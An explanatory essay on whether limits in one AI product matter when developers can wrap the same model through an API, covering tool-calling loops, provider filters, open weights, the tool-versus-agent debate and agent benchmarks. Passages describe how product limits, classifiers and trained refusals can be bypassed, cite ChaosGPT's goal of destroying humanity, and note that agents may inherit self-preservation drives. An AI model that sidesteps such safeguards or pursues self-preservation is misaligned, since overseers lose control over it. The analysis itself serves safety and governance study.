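# The wrapper argument: whether limits in one AI product matter when others can call the same model

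## What an AI product adds to a shared model

The wrapper argument is that the limits companies build into AI products constrain nothing, because any outside developer can pay to use the same underlying model and wrap it in code that leaves the limits out. For example, a company can design an assistant that only gives advice, that asks before acting, or that turns down long tasks nobody is watching. The argument matters for how cautious a company should make its own product and for whether regulators gain anything by attending to product design. Testing it requires separating the restrictions that belong to a product from those that come with the model.

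Here, a model is a trained network that turns input text or images into output, and several products can share one. Most people use a model through a product such as a chat app. Software uses it through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets an outside program send requests and receive the model's replies. A product's application layer is everything it adds around the model, including its instructions, interface, tools and approval steps.

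In an assistant, a person reads each reply and decides what happens next. An agent instead "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", the definition Willison (2025) settled on in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. A tool is ordinary software, such as a web search or a payment function, that the model can call by name. The code that runs the loop and supplies the tools is called a scaffold, harness or wrapper. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, treat agency as a matter of degree and do not count a bare language model as an agent. They say a company may serve only the model, and its customers may add the parts that make it more agentic.

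### One request through an assistant

Suppose a person types "find and book a flight under $300" into a travel assistant whose maker has designed it to advise only. As in current products, the model receives more than that sentence. The product puts hidden instructions before it, such as "help the user compare fares and never make a purchase". It also attaches the earlier conversation, because a model keeps no memory from one request to the next. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programmer's tutorial, demonstrates this. The author told a bare chatbot about a blue shirt and then asked what colour the shirt was. The model could not answer until the program re-sent the whole exchange with every question.

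Last comes the list of tools. This assistant's list contains a fare search and nothing that can pay.

The model's output then returns to the product. If the output is a request for a fare search, the product's code runs the search and sends the results back to the model for another round. If it is ordinary text, such as a list of three fares with links, the product displays it. The software stops at that point, and the person either picks a fare and pays on the airline's site or closes the window.

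An instruction, a missing payment tool, and a design that only produces text on a screen kept the assistant from booking. All three limits are in the application layer. The model's own replies don't reliably show where a limit comes from. In the tutorial, a small model called mistral-small had a tool for turning on the heating, but when the user's request did not mention the tool, it replied that it could not control physical devices. Likewise, an assistant's "I can't book flights" may reflect its tools or its instructions, or may be false.

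### The same request through a developer's program

Suppose a developer writes a program that calls the same model over the API. The travel assistant's hidden instructions don't apply, because they were only text that the assistant's maker sent with its own requests. A minimal request in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* has four fields: the name of the model, a limit on the length of the reply, a list of tools and the messages. The developer puts the user's sentence in the messages, along with any instructions they want to add. They also add two tools of their own to the tool list, one to search fares and one to book. Each entry gives the tool's name, a plain description and a schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts.

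The model's first reply is a tool call, which is structured text that names the fare search and fills in the cities, the date and the price ceiling. The call has no effect until the developer's code reads it, queries a fare service and sends the results back to the model along with the conversation so far. The second reply names the booking tool and a flight at $274. The code charges a stored card and returns a confirmation number. The third reply is ordinary text with the flight details, and the loop ends. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence in five steps and adds that a program can continue for as many tool calls as the task requires.

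The model can reach the airline only through the developer's code. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, and Google's *Function calling* likewise makes the application responsible for execution. The tutorial demonstrates this separation with a temperature tool that was connected to nothing and always returned 25. The model reported that the room was at 25 degrees.

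In the developer's program, the $300 budget is a phrase in a message, which a capable model will usually respect. It becomes a hard limit only if the developer writes code that blocks any higher payment. The model may also fill in details that the user left out. When the tutorial's author asked for the temperature without naming a room, the model sometimes asked a question and sometimes filled in "living room". A made-up departure airport does little harm in the advisory assistant, because a person sees the suggestion before paying. The developer's program would buy a ticket from the wrong city unless the developer had added an approval step.

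The API gives developers the whole model, including skills that the company's own assistant never used. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for tools that run shell commands, edit files and control a desktop or a browser. It has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with these exact definitions, so the models call these tools more reliably than a developer's own equivalents. A company can therefore sell API access to a model trained to use a browser even if its own assistant never uses one. A developer who gave the model a browser tool would not need to write a booking function, because the model could use a booking website. Chan and colleagues give a flight-booking website as an example of an outside service that an agent uses to buy tickets for its user.

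### Restrictions by layer

An outside developer who uses the API gets some restrictions along with the model's skills. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty mechanisms for governing AI at inference time, when a trained model is answering requests, using documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as of May 2026. The restrictions that matter for the flight example are shown below, rearranged around the outside developer's position.

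| Restriction | Does it reach an outside developer? | Who enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | The provider, through training | Manipulative prompts get past them; retraining can remove them |
| Filters on the provider's servers | Yes, though some are optional | The provider | They miss disguised requests and ignore harmless-looking ones |
| Account checks and terms of use | Yes | The provider's staff and systems | They often act late; a banned user may open another account |
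| Hidden instructions | No | The product's maker, relying on the model to comply | Users or hostile web pages override them; outsiders never send them |
| List of tools | No | The product's code | One general tool can replace many missing ones; outsiders write their own list |
| Approval buttons | Only if the developer adds them | The product's code and the person clicking | People click without reading; outsiders leave them out |
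| Usage caps | Product caps no, API caps yes | The product's maker or the provider | A short task fits under them; outsiders face only the API's caps |

Trained refusals are part of the model's parameters, so they are present in every product that uses the model. A provider could in principle train a model never to make purchases, and every developer would then inherit that limit. But providers sell the ability to act as a feature. In their documentation, OpenAI lists issuing refunds among its examples of what a tool might do, and Anthropic lists sending an email and updating a record.

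Server filters differ between providers. As Ansari found, Amazon sells a configurable filtering layer, while Anthropic screens traffic on its own servers. Google lets callers set blocking thresholds in four categories of harm and keeps fixed filters for personal data and for material showing child sexual abuse. OpenAI's moderation service behaves like part of the application. It is a free, separate endpoint that a program calls before or after its main request, and a developer who never calls it gets no screening from it. Anthropic's classifiers act outside the application. When they block an answer, the developer's program receives "refusal" as the reason the reply stopped, and the loop ends. All these filters do little about the flight, because they look for prohibited content and a request for a cheap ticket contains none.

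The controls on a model also depend on the service a developer uses to reach it. Anthropic's Claude models are available through Google's cloud, where Google runs its own classifier on image inputs in addition to Anthropic's. For some models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Google also logs prompts and responses for 60 days.

Account checks give a provider someone to hold responsible. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Anthropic can throttle, suspend or terminate a customer that breaks its usage policy. Ansari distinguishes account identity from the full customer checks that banks perform, and rates it adequate against unsophisticated users and deployers, partial against moderately capable ones and inadequate against states. Terms of use are also the easiest place for a provider to turn a product rule into a general one. For example, they could forbid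 unattended purchases. Enforcement would be hard but possible, because the booking call and its result both pass through the provider's servers, and Chan and colleagues point out that whoever operates a system can in principle see its inputs and outputs.

The tool list is the firmest limit within the product because it does not depend on the model's behaviour. Hidden instructions work only as long as the model follows them, but if the product has no code that can make a payment, no prompt will produce one. The limit is weaker when a tool can do many things. An assistant with no booking function can still book flights if it has full control of a logged-in browser.

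Providers offer outside developers optional approval steps. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes an approval policy for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services. The policy can pause a run until someone approves the call. For models that operate a computer, Anthropic runs classifiers that check screenshots for hidden malicious instructions and, if they find any, steer the model to ask the user for confirmation. Ansari notes that developers can opt out of these classifiers. In the flight example, the developer would decide whether to require confirmation before payment.

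Products and APIs have separate usage caps. A product may limit how many messages a person can send each day, but that cap applies only within the product. In May 2026, Anthropic's API limits ranged from 50 requests a minute on the entry tier to 4,000 on the highest numbered tier. The flight took three requests. Both kinds of cap limit the volume of use but not the kind of task. The loop that Anthropic runs on its own servers for tools such as web search has something closer to a limit on long unattended work. After a maximum number of rounds, it returns the task marked as paused, and the developer's program then re-sends the conversation to continue the work.

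### Who authorises the tools

An outside agent needs a tool that the cautious product withheld, so it matters a good deal whether providers control which tools a developer may offer. Ansari records that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI restricts access to individual tools at the API, which leaves authorisation to the application. Sandboxing, which means running a tool in an isolated environment where it cannot damage anything else, is also mostly the customer's job, though OpenAI includes a sandbox in its toolkit for building agents.

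This seems slightly at odds with the survey's headline result that fifteen of twenty mechanisms already have a working commercial basis, since Ansari counts both agent permissions and tool sandboxing among the fifteen. The two findings are compatible because providers mostly supply features for developers to use on their own programs. A typical example is a strict schema check, which can guarantee that a booking call contains a flight number and a price in the right format, but not that the developer should have a booking tool at all.

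Ansari confirmed by keyword search that each capability appeared in its cited source but did not read every source in full, and providers constantly revise their documentation. The current documentation still agrees with the survey on this point. In Anthropic's *Define tools*, the caller specifies tools in the request itself. OpenAI's developers declare their functions in much the same way, and must execute each call and return the result. Neither procedure includes a step where the provider approves a particular tool first.

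Tools that run on the provider's own machines are a partial exception. Anthropic runs web searches, web page retrieval and certain kinds of code itself, and could decline to. But it reports that the vast majority of tool traffic consists of functions that developers define and run themselves. Hosted agents give the provider more control. In the service that OpenAI's *Functions* describes, OpenAI's harness keeps the agent's turn going while the developer's code answers the function calls. A provider that runs this loop can easily add a pause or a confirmation step. However, as long as the plain API remains on sale, a developer who dislikes the pause can go back to running the loop themselves.

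### The reach of the argument, and open weights

The wrapper argument concerns product limits, which are restrictions found only in one product's application layer. In the flight example, these are the hidden instructions, the tool list, the approval button and the product's own message caps. The argument does not apply to trained refusals, mandatory server filters or account suspensions, because outside developers face those too.

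Ansari distinguishes between controls inside the model, controls in the software that runs it, and controls at the provider. Someone who retrains a model can remove the first kind, but the other two remain unless that person also runs the software or the platform. A developer with an ordinary API account has full control of the surrounding software but little or no control over the model's parameters or the provider's servers. So the same rule can be trivial or difficult to escape depending on where a company puts it. "Ask before paying" is a product limit when it is a button in a travel app. If it were written into the API terms or trained into the model, it would also reach outside developers, though imperfectly.

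Open-weight models give users much more room to avoid a product's limits. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the published parameters and run the model. Requests on a private machine don't pass through a provider's server, so no provider can filter them or suspend the user's account. Ansari concludes that such use has no shared monitoring. The agent in Educated Guesswork's tutorial ran on the author's own computer, though nearly the same code could use a commercial model instead. Its Mistral model came with default instructions, including one to ask for clarification when a question is unclear, but the author removed them for one of the later experiments.

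Trained refusals remain in a downloaded model until someone trains them away, which earlier research cited by Ansari has shown to be possible. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can add filters and account checks, but these apply only to its own service. A developer who runs a model locally mainly gives up performance. The tutorial reports that hosted models were a lot more capable, and that the small local model needed explicit instructions to use the heating tool. Ansari expects the difference to shrink as open-weight models approach the abilities of the best commercial ones.

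## The argument that product limits constrain nothing

The wrapper argument runs together several claims that could be true or false separately. Written out, its premises are these:

1. The company sells outside developers the same model that runs its own product, or publishes the parameters.
2. The limit sits in the product's application layer.
3. The API omits the limit, and nothing in the model's training or the terms of use puts it back.
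4. A developer can turn the model into an agent cheaply.
5. Those who want an agent will build one, or buy one from somebody who has.

The advisory travel assistant meets the first three premises by construction. The fourth also looks sound. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design for agents that act in the physical world. The design's control loop fits in a few lines of code, and coding agents run on the same loop. The fifth premise is the doubtful one, because it concerns what people do rather than how software works.

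### Three conclusions

The most modest conclusion is that a product limit will not stop a determined developer. It requires the first four premises, but the fourth only in a weak form, since only that one developer has to be able to afford an agent. The fifth is true by definition, because a determined developer is one who will go ahead. This conclusion is very hard to deny for a model that anyone can pay to use.

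A much bolder conclusion is that the limit does not reduce the total amount of agent use. This needs all five premises, and the fifth has to cover nearly everyone the limit turns away. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask the travel assistant to book a flight. Ten write their own program, ninety subscribe to another company's agent, and the remaining 900 click the link and pay on the airline's site. The developers get what they wanted, but the limit still prevents 900 of the 1,000 unattended bookings. Even if anyone can build an agent, many people won't build or buy one because they don't know that agents exist, don't care enough to look for one, or would rather book the flight themselves.

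One determined developer can sell an agent to a million people who cannot program, so agent use could recover with few builders as long as there were many buyers. The conclusion that product limits constrain nothing also assumes that people want agents regardless of which products they use, but someone who has only used an advisory assistant may never think of looking for anything else.

Some companies and funders support augmentation, in which a person works with the model step by step, hoping to favour it over use in which the person hands the task over. The third conclusion of the wrapper argument is that this spending favours neither, because agents run on the same models. The second and third premises contribute little here, since they are about limits and not investments. The conclusion also depends on the premise that whatever the money improves will help agents about as much as it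 helps augmentation.

That premise holds for money spent on training the model, because every developer with API access gets the better model. It is much less plausible for money spent on the application layer. A good screen for comparing fares, like a product limit, is part of the application, so developers who call the same model do not get it. Competitors would have to copy the screen, and an agent that books flights unattended does not need one.

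### From tool AI to Auto-GPT

The dispute is older than commercial language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage together with readers' replies. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the user there. In his description, both kinds of program first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent carries out A.

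Karnofsky thought it was good news that this difference was so small. If the two steps are separable, programmers can choose not to write the instructions that execute the action. Some of his readers drew the opposite conclusion. "Tools can be used to build agents," one wrote. Another reasoned that the technology for a general-purpose tool would also work for a general-purpose agent, and that people would not want agents any less than they already did.

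Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. People had told him that rival teams would build agents to gain power quickly. He answered that programmers that reckless would ignore safety theory too, so the sensible response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In effect, he granted that a tool's design will not stop a determined developer.

One reader questioned whether people build everything they can imagine, since nobody is known to have built a cobalt bomb or a nuclear weapon that could crack a planet. The reader conceded that those weapons require enormous infrastructure and political will, while an agent might require only the knowledge of how to make one, once computers were powerful enough. The reader was stating the fourth premise a decade before anyone could test it.

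Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He expected a planning tool and an agent to work in much the same way internally, because both need a model of the world and a way to search through plans. He also denied that software normally gives advice instead of acting. A computer reallocates memory without the user's permission, and a car changes its fuel mix without consulting the driver. He argued that programmers involve a person only where the person's advice is useful enough to justify asking for it, which it usually isn't. This supports the fifth premise up to a point, but hardly anyone wants to make decisions about memory, while many people want to choose their own flight.

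Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, suggested that a tool's own advice might push people to turn it into an agent. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself. Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. A commenter objected that a tool instructed to do one finite thing and stop would not create an agent. A defender of the argument replied that the tool could suggest such a plan and then stop, leaving the user to carry it out, but conceded that this was a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalised. Another commenter worried that people might make a tool more of an agent bit by bit, because each change seems like a good idea at the time.

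The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the fullest case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which gives an economic argument and a technical one. The economic argument is that requiring a person to approve every step limits speed. If human review takes up half the time of each trading decision, no improvement to the trading program can more than double the overall speed. Gwern also describes how the human role shrank in "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, decided a growing number of games.

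The technical half of the argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to look up will outperform one that can't. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by declining to act, but a tool can't do everything an agent does. Gwern concluded that a world with only tools would be a "highly unstable equilibrium".

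Gwern was right that people would build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that labs are trying to make their models agentic because users want it. The case that product limits constrain nothing is weaker. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption, and says only that the pressure to adopt agents will always be there. How much people use agents could still differ widely at any given time. The pressure also varies with the task. A trading firm can't wait for a human click, but a traveller loses almost nothing by taking ten seconds to confirm a fare.

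In the spring of 2023, hobbyists tested the fourth premise with Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, small programs that called a language model in a loop. The model broke a goal into subtasks, worked on each one, sometimes with other software, and decided what to do next. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, described the programs that April in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. He found them limited and error-prone, and was struck mainly by how little work they had taken. BabyAGI had taken about three days to build, and GPT-4 had written all of its code. Herd predicted an internet full of such bots within a year. Somebody had already given a copy of Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and named it ChaosGPT, though Herd thought it was too stupid to get very far.

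Several commenters thought the programs' failures counted against Herd. One had spent a few days with both programs and found that they lost track of even simple jobs, such as writing a series of blog posts from a list. The model had seemed far more coherent in ordinary chats, and the commenter concluded that much of that coherence had come from a person's steady corrections. Another said that Auto-GPT made GPT-4 less worrying. This commenter reasoned that if the model had the raw ability to find its way around the world, even a crude loop should bring it out, so the failure was evidence against the whole family of approaches, not just one clumsy program.

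Others thought the details of the loop mattered more than this. One had tried to run long games of Dungeons & Dragons with ChatGPT, and reported that asking for a summary when the conversation filled up, then starting again from the summary, worked much better than carrying on until the model forgot the plot. Another commenter predicted that a model would do far better in a loop if its makers trained it for that use, just as ChatGPT was a better chatbot than the GPT-3 model it was built on. Seven months later, someone replied that this had turned out to be true.

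The sceptics described the programs of 2023 accurately but drew the wrong lesson about the approach. Their observations still matter to the wrapper argument because they help show what makes an agent cheap to build. A simple loop that achieved little with a model trained to chat achieves a great deal with one trained to use tools. Outside developers can build agents cheaply largely because providers have already paid for that training and sell the result through the API. A provider that wanted fewer agents would have more effect by changing what it trains its models to do than by restricting its own app.

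### When one agent is enough

The wrapper argument is hardest to answer when the feared outcome is a catastrophe that a single agent could cause. Herd wrote that defence is harder than offence, so if anyone can build and use such a system for malevolent purposes, one attempt will eventually get past the defences. A commenter who had just learned of ChaosGPT decided the right test was whether anyone on the planet could destroy the world with the system if they seriously tried. If someone could, the argument needs only the modest conclusion about determined developers, and it hardly matters that 900 of 1,000 travellers went back to clicking links.

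If each of *n* agents has the same small, independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 10,000 and there are 100,000 agents, that chance is above 99.99%, and halving the number of agents only lowers it to 99.3%. With 1,000 agents, the chance is about 9.5%, and halving their number lowers it to 4.9%. Reducing the number of agents therefore lowers the risk almost proportionally when catastrophe is unlikely, but barely lowers it when catastrophe is nearly certain. Even then, it gives people more time to prepare. If each agent carries a constant risk per year, halving their number doubles the average time until the first catastrophe.

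The calculation treats all agents alike, and a defender of the wrapper argument can fairly object that product limits mainly turn away casual users, while a developer determined to do harm will go around them. This objection is sound for deliberate misuse but much weaker for accidents. Another of Herd's commenters held that ChaosGPT was no more dangerous than Auto-GPT with a request to make cookies, because the danger lay in a powerful system pursuing any goal at all. Others in the discussion disagreed. But if accidents are a large part of the risk, an agent used by a careless traveller adds to it too, and a limit that applies to such users removes some of the danger.

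Many harms also grow with the amount of use rather than depending on one decisive event. If one unattended booking in 500 is for the wrong airport, a million bookings produce 2,000 useless tickets and half a million produce 1,000. Misdirected emails, mistaken payments and deleted files follow the same pattern. The loss of skill that Gwern describes in people who follow a machine's choices without being able to check them may follow it too. These harms depend on total agent use, so a limit reduces them to the extent that the use it blocks does not move to other products.

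The choice of model also affects the catastrophic case. One commenter on Herd's post pointed out that OpenAI could shut down an agent that depends on its API, but no company could do the same to an agent running on an open-weight model.

### Better tools and better agents

Differential development means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to more dangerous ones. A funder who believes in it might well support augmentation tools, reasoning that they deliver much of AI's benefit while people keep making the decisions. If the third conclusion is true, that spending is pointless, and according to one version of the argument it is harmful.

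That version starts from the observation that language models became good at forecasting and planning while they were still not very agentic. Earlier writing on AI risk had often assumed that the first agents would plan poorly, so the world would have some experience with weak agents before it faced strong ones. But any later agent can query these language models, so it starts out with a capable planner. Every improvement to the models raises that starting point.

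Better planning in a tool may even help agents more than it helps people. People can already plan at a human level, so they gain fairly little when a tool goes from poor to human-level planning, while an agent with no other planner gains a great deal. Some safety research raises the same concern, because a technique that stops a model from making things up also makes it a better planner for whoever calls it, including agents. One possible conclusion is that developers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools, so that agents arrive while the planners available to them are still weak.

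That policy would be a gamble, because it works only if people learn from the failures of weak agents before strong ones appear. One of Herd's commenters hoped for roughly this sequence: an agent causes a frightening but survivable incident, the provider ends it by cutting off API access, and governments start to take the larger risk seriously. Nobody can rely on that happening. Meanwhile, the policy would add to every harm that grows with use.

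The argument also treats all tools alike. An agent can use a planner directly, but it gets much less from a product that helps an editor check a source, or that shows a manager what an agent has done and lets them reverse it. Differential development is about relative speed, so a tool can be worth funding even if it helps both agents and the people who oversee them. For example, funding a product that made agents 10% more effective and their overseers 30% more effective would favour the overseers.

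A commenter in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who knows how to build an aligned system could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent, whether or not the system was made of tools. On this view, the danger applies to every line of alignment research, so it is hardly a reason to reject one in particular. This is a good answer for a researcher choosing between two safety projects, because the objection applies equally to both. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to build a more powerful planner at all.

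### A non-agentic predictor inside a scaffold

Researchers who want to build powerful AI without agency have had to address the wrapper argument. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true. They argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of these should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their design eliminates goals, restricts the system's actions to producing probabilities, and keeps no memory between queries.

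They then explain how a user could undo all this, on purpose or by accident. The user repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and outside code carries out the answers. New observations go into the next query, which supplies the missing memory. This is essentially the flight-booking loop with a different model.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second instance of the Scientist AI as a guard. It estimates the probability that a question or its answer would cause harm, and withholds the answer if that probability exceeds a threshold. The guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards. This answers the wrapper argument only if the guard runs on the provider's servers, because a guard inside one company's app would be just another product limit. They also stress that technical measures will not be enough without social coordination, including regulation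 and international treaties.

A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) included the scaffold in the design. The paper describes a Predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers once people use them. Any agency the system needs goes into explicit scaffold code that people can audit. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agentic scaffold that proposes to deploy a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and other, partly independent controls supplement its assessment.

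The formal safety result covers only the Predictor. Under this result, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group with similar training loss. The second is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues expect the first number to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require it to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that the true share is small for any specific scenario.

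The result does not cover misuse or the safety of agentic scaffolds built on the Predictor, so the 2026 paper accepts that a determined developer can turn a non-agentic model into an agent. But it gives a reason to doubt the third conclusion. An agent built on an ordinary language model may also have human-like drives, such as self-preservation, that the model picked up in training, while one built on the Predictor should have only the goals in its scaffold, where an auditor can read them. Investment in such a model could therefore make agents safer even if developers built just as many of them.

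This benefit depends on developers choosing the Predictor over models trained to act, and if Gwern is right, they won't. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search databases, run code and call other tools while the Predictor remains passive, but they leave the design of a full agent to future work. An honest Predictor also does little to help if the developer writes a harmful goal into the scaffold. The 2025 paper had already warned that asking a Scientist AI for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers of agents, even though the system has no reward to maximise.

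## How much work it takes to build an agent on the same model

The fourth premise of the wrapper argument is that a developer can turn a model into an agent with little work or money. This holds for work that stays on the developer's own computer, such as repairing software. The agent's code fits on a page, a repair costs between a few cents and a few dollars, and capable models usually do about as well in a simple loop as in their makers' own products. The premise is less certain for agents that must log in to other companies' services, spend money and deal with customers.

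### The loop

In outline, the program that turns a model into an agent is:

```
messages = [instructions, task]
repeat up to 300 times:
    reply = call_model(messages)
    add reply to messages
    command = find_command(reply)
    if command is "submit":
        return the finished work
    output = run_in_shell(command, time_limit = 60 seconds)
    add output to messages
return "ran out of steps"
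```

The function `call_model` sends an API request. `run_in_shell` passes a command to the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer, and stops any command that runs for more than a minute. Auto-GPT ran a similar loop in 2023 with a model far less trained in using tools.

The free program mini-SWE-agent stays close to this outline. Its developers, a team from Princeton and Stanford, wrote the agent itself in about 100 lines of Python, with somewhat more code for connecting to a model and starting a run. Its only tool is bash, the standard Linux shell. In 2024 the same team had built SWE-agent, a more elaborate program with special tools for viewing and editing files. A year later they found that better models had made most of these tools unnecessary, because a model that can use the shell can search, edit and test code with ordinary commands.

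*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a programmer's reading of the code, adds that the program looks for a command in the text of the model's reply instead of using the API's tool-calling feature, so it works with practically any model. Each command runs on its own, so a developer can move the agent into an isolated container by swapping one function call for another. Someone who doesn't want to write the ten lines can install and start the program with a single command.

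### One software repair

The usual test for such programs is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. The research group Epoch AI explains on its *SWE-bench Verified* page how it runs the test. The model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and changes the code. The benchmark then runs the project's own tests on the result.

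Suppose a user reports that a calendar library crashes on 29 February. The loop sends the report to the model, with instructions to reply with one shell command at a time. The model's first command searches the project for the function named in the error message. The loop runs the search and adds the matching file names to the conversation. Next the model prints the relevant file, writes a three-line script that reproduces the crash, edits the faulty line and runs the script again. The crash is gone, but when the model runs the project's existing tests, one now fails. The model corrects the edit, reruns the tests and submits the fix.

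Every call to the model sends the whole conversation again, so the cost grows faster than the number of steps. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. If the first call contains *a* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then *n* calls send *na* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured *a* and *d* for mini-SWE-agent running the model GLM-5.3-Flash on 45 of the hardest repairs. The first call contained 1,382 tokens, 554 of which were the bug report, and a typical step added 648. At those rates, 40 calls send about 560,000 tokens and 80 calls send about 2.2 million. Discounts on repeated text lower the bill. GLM's maker charges 29% of its normal price for text it has recently processed, and DeepSeek charges 3%.

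In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* table of September 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 running in mini-SWE-agent averaged 1.61 million tokens, $1.92 and nine and a half minutes per repair. Some newer models scored higher and cost much less. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 93% of the tasks at four cents per task, so attempting all 500 would cost about $20.

### Simple loops and the makers' own products

Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents of their own, Claude Code and Codex, and both companies put a great deal of engineering into them. If that engineering were essential, an outside developer with a ten-line loop would get a much weaker agent from the same model. Vals AI ran two models both ways:

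| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |

The simple loop solved more tasks with both models. It also cost two to three times as much and took about four times as long, so it may have done better because it worked longer, not because of its design. Chance could also account for part of the difference. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten identical runs of one model in one scaffold differed by up to 6 points.

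The benchmark also has little room left to measure improvement, since Claude Opus 5 solves 97% of its tasks. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. Epoch AI labels it flawed and has estimated that 5–10% of its tasks contain errors. The table is good evidence that a simple loop can match the products on repairs of this kind, but not that it outperforms them.

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source coding agent OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs unchanged to separate scaffold effects from chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered 13% of outcomes in the median comparison. Repeating a run unchanged also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

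They also removed parts of Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks in the ordinary product, 36 or 37 without the file-editing tools, and 34 without the shell. It also solved 34 in a year-old release of the product. Forty-five tasks are too few to detect a modest improvement, but a year of product development evidently hadn't greatly changed what the model could repair.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar result in February 2026 with a different measure. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a simple loop of acting and observing. When it repeatedly resampled the results at random, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, so the two scaffolds were nearly tied.

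For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own scaffold, Triframe, in only 14.5% of samples, though this difference was not statistically significant either. Before each Triframe action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. The result therefore supports the claim that outsiders can match a maker's product, but not that they can do so with a minimal scaffold of ten lines.

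METR considered several ways it might have underrated the products. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. METR thought that more prompting not to give up early could moderately help both products, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better in it. The test also suited Claude Code and Codex badly, because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more, although no user was present.

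### Where the scaffold changes the result

The strongest contrary evidence comes from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. The benchmark's team first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, where it scored 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the model scored 78% in Claude Code, and 95% after grading mistakes were corrected. A developer who relied on the first score would have underestimated the model's ability by about half.

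The older Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, so Claude Code wasn't the better scaffold for every model. CORE-Agent was more than a bare loop, since it used a software library in which the model acts by writing code, and it gave the model fairly detailed instructions. The team suspected that such instructions had helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. If so, developers of an outside agent can make a strong model perform worse by giving it overly detailed instructions.

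GPT-5 did better in its maker's agent, Codex, than in the simpler mini-SWE-agent on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), it scored 49.6% in Codex and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent. The survey treats this as an observational comparison, because nobody ran the entries as a controlled experiment. Still, the gap of nearly 16 points is large, and it suggests that using a simple loop lowered GPT-5's score on this work more than it lowers newer models' scores on bug repairs.

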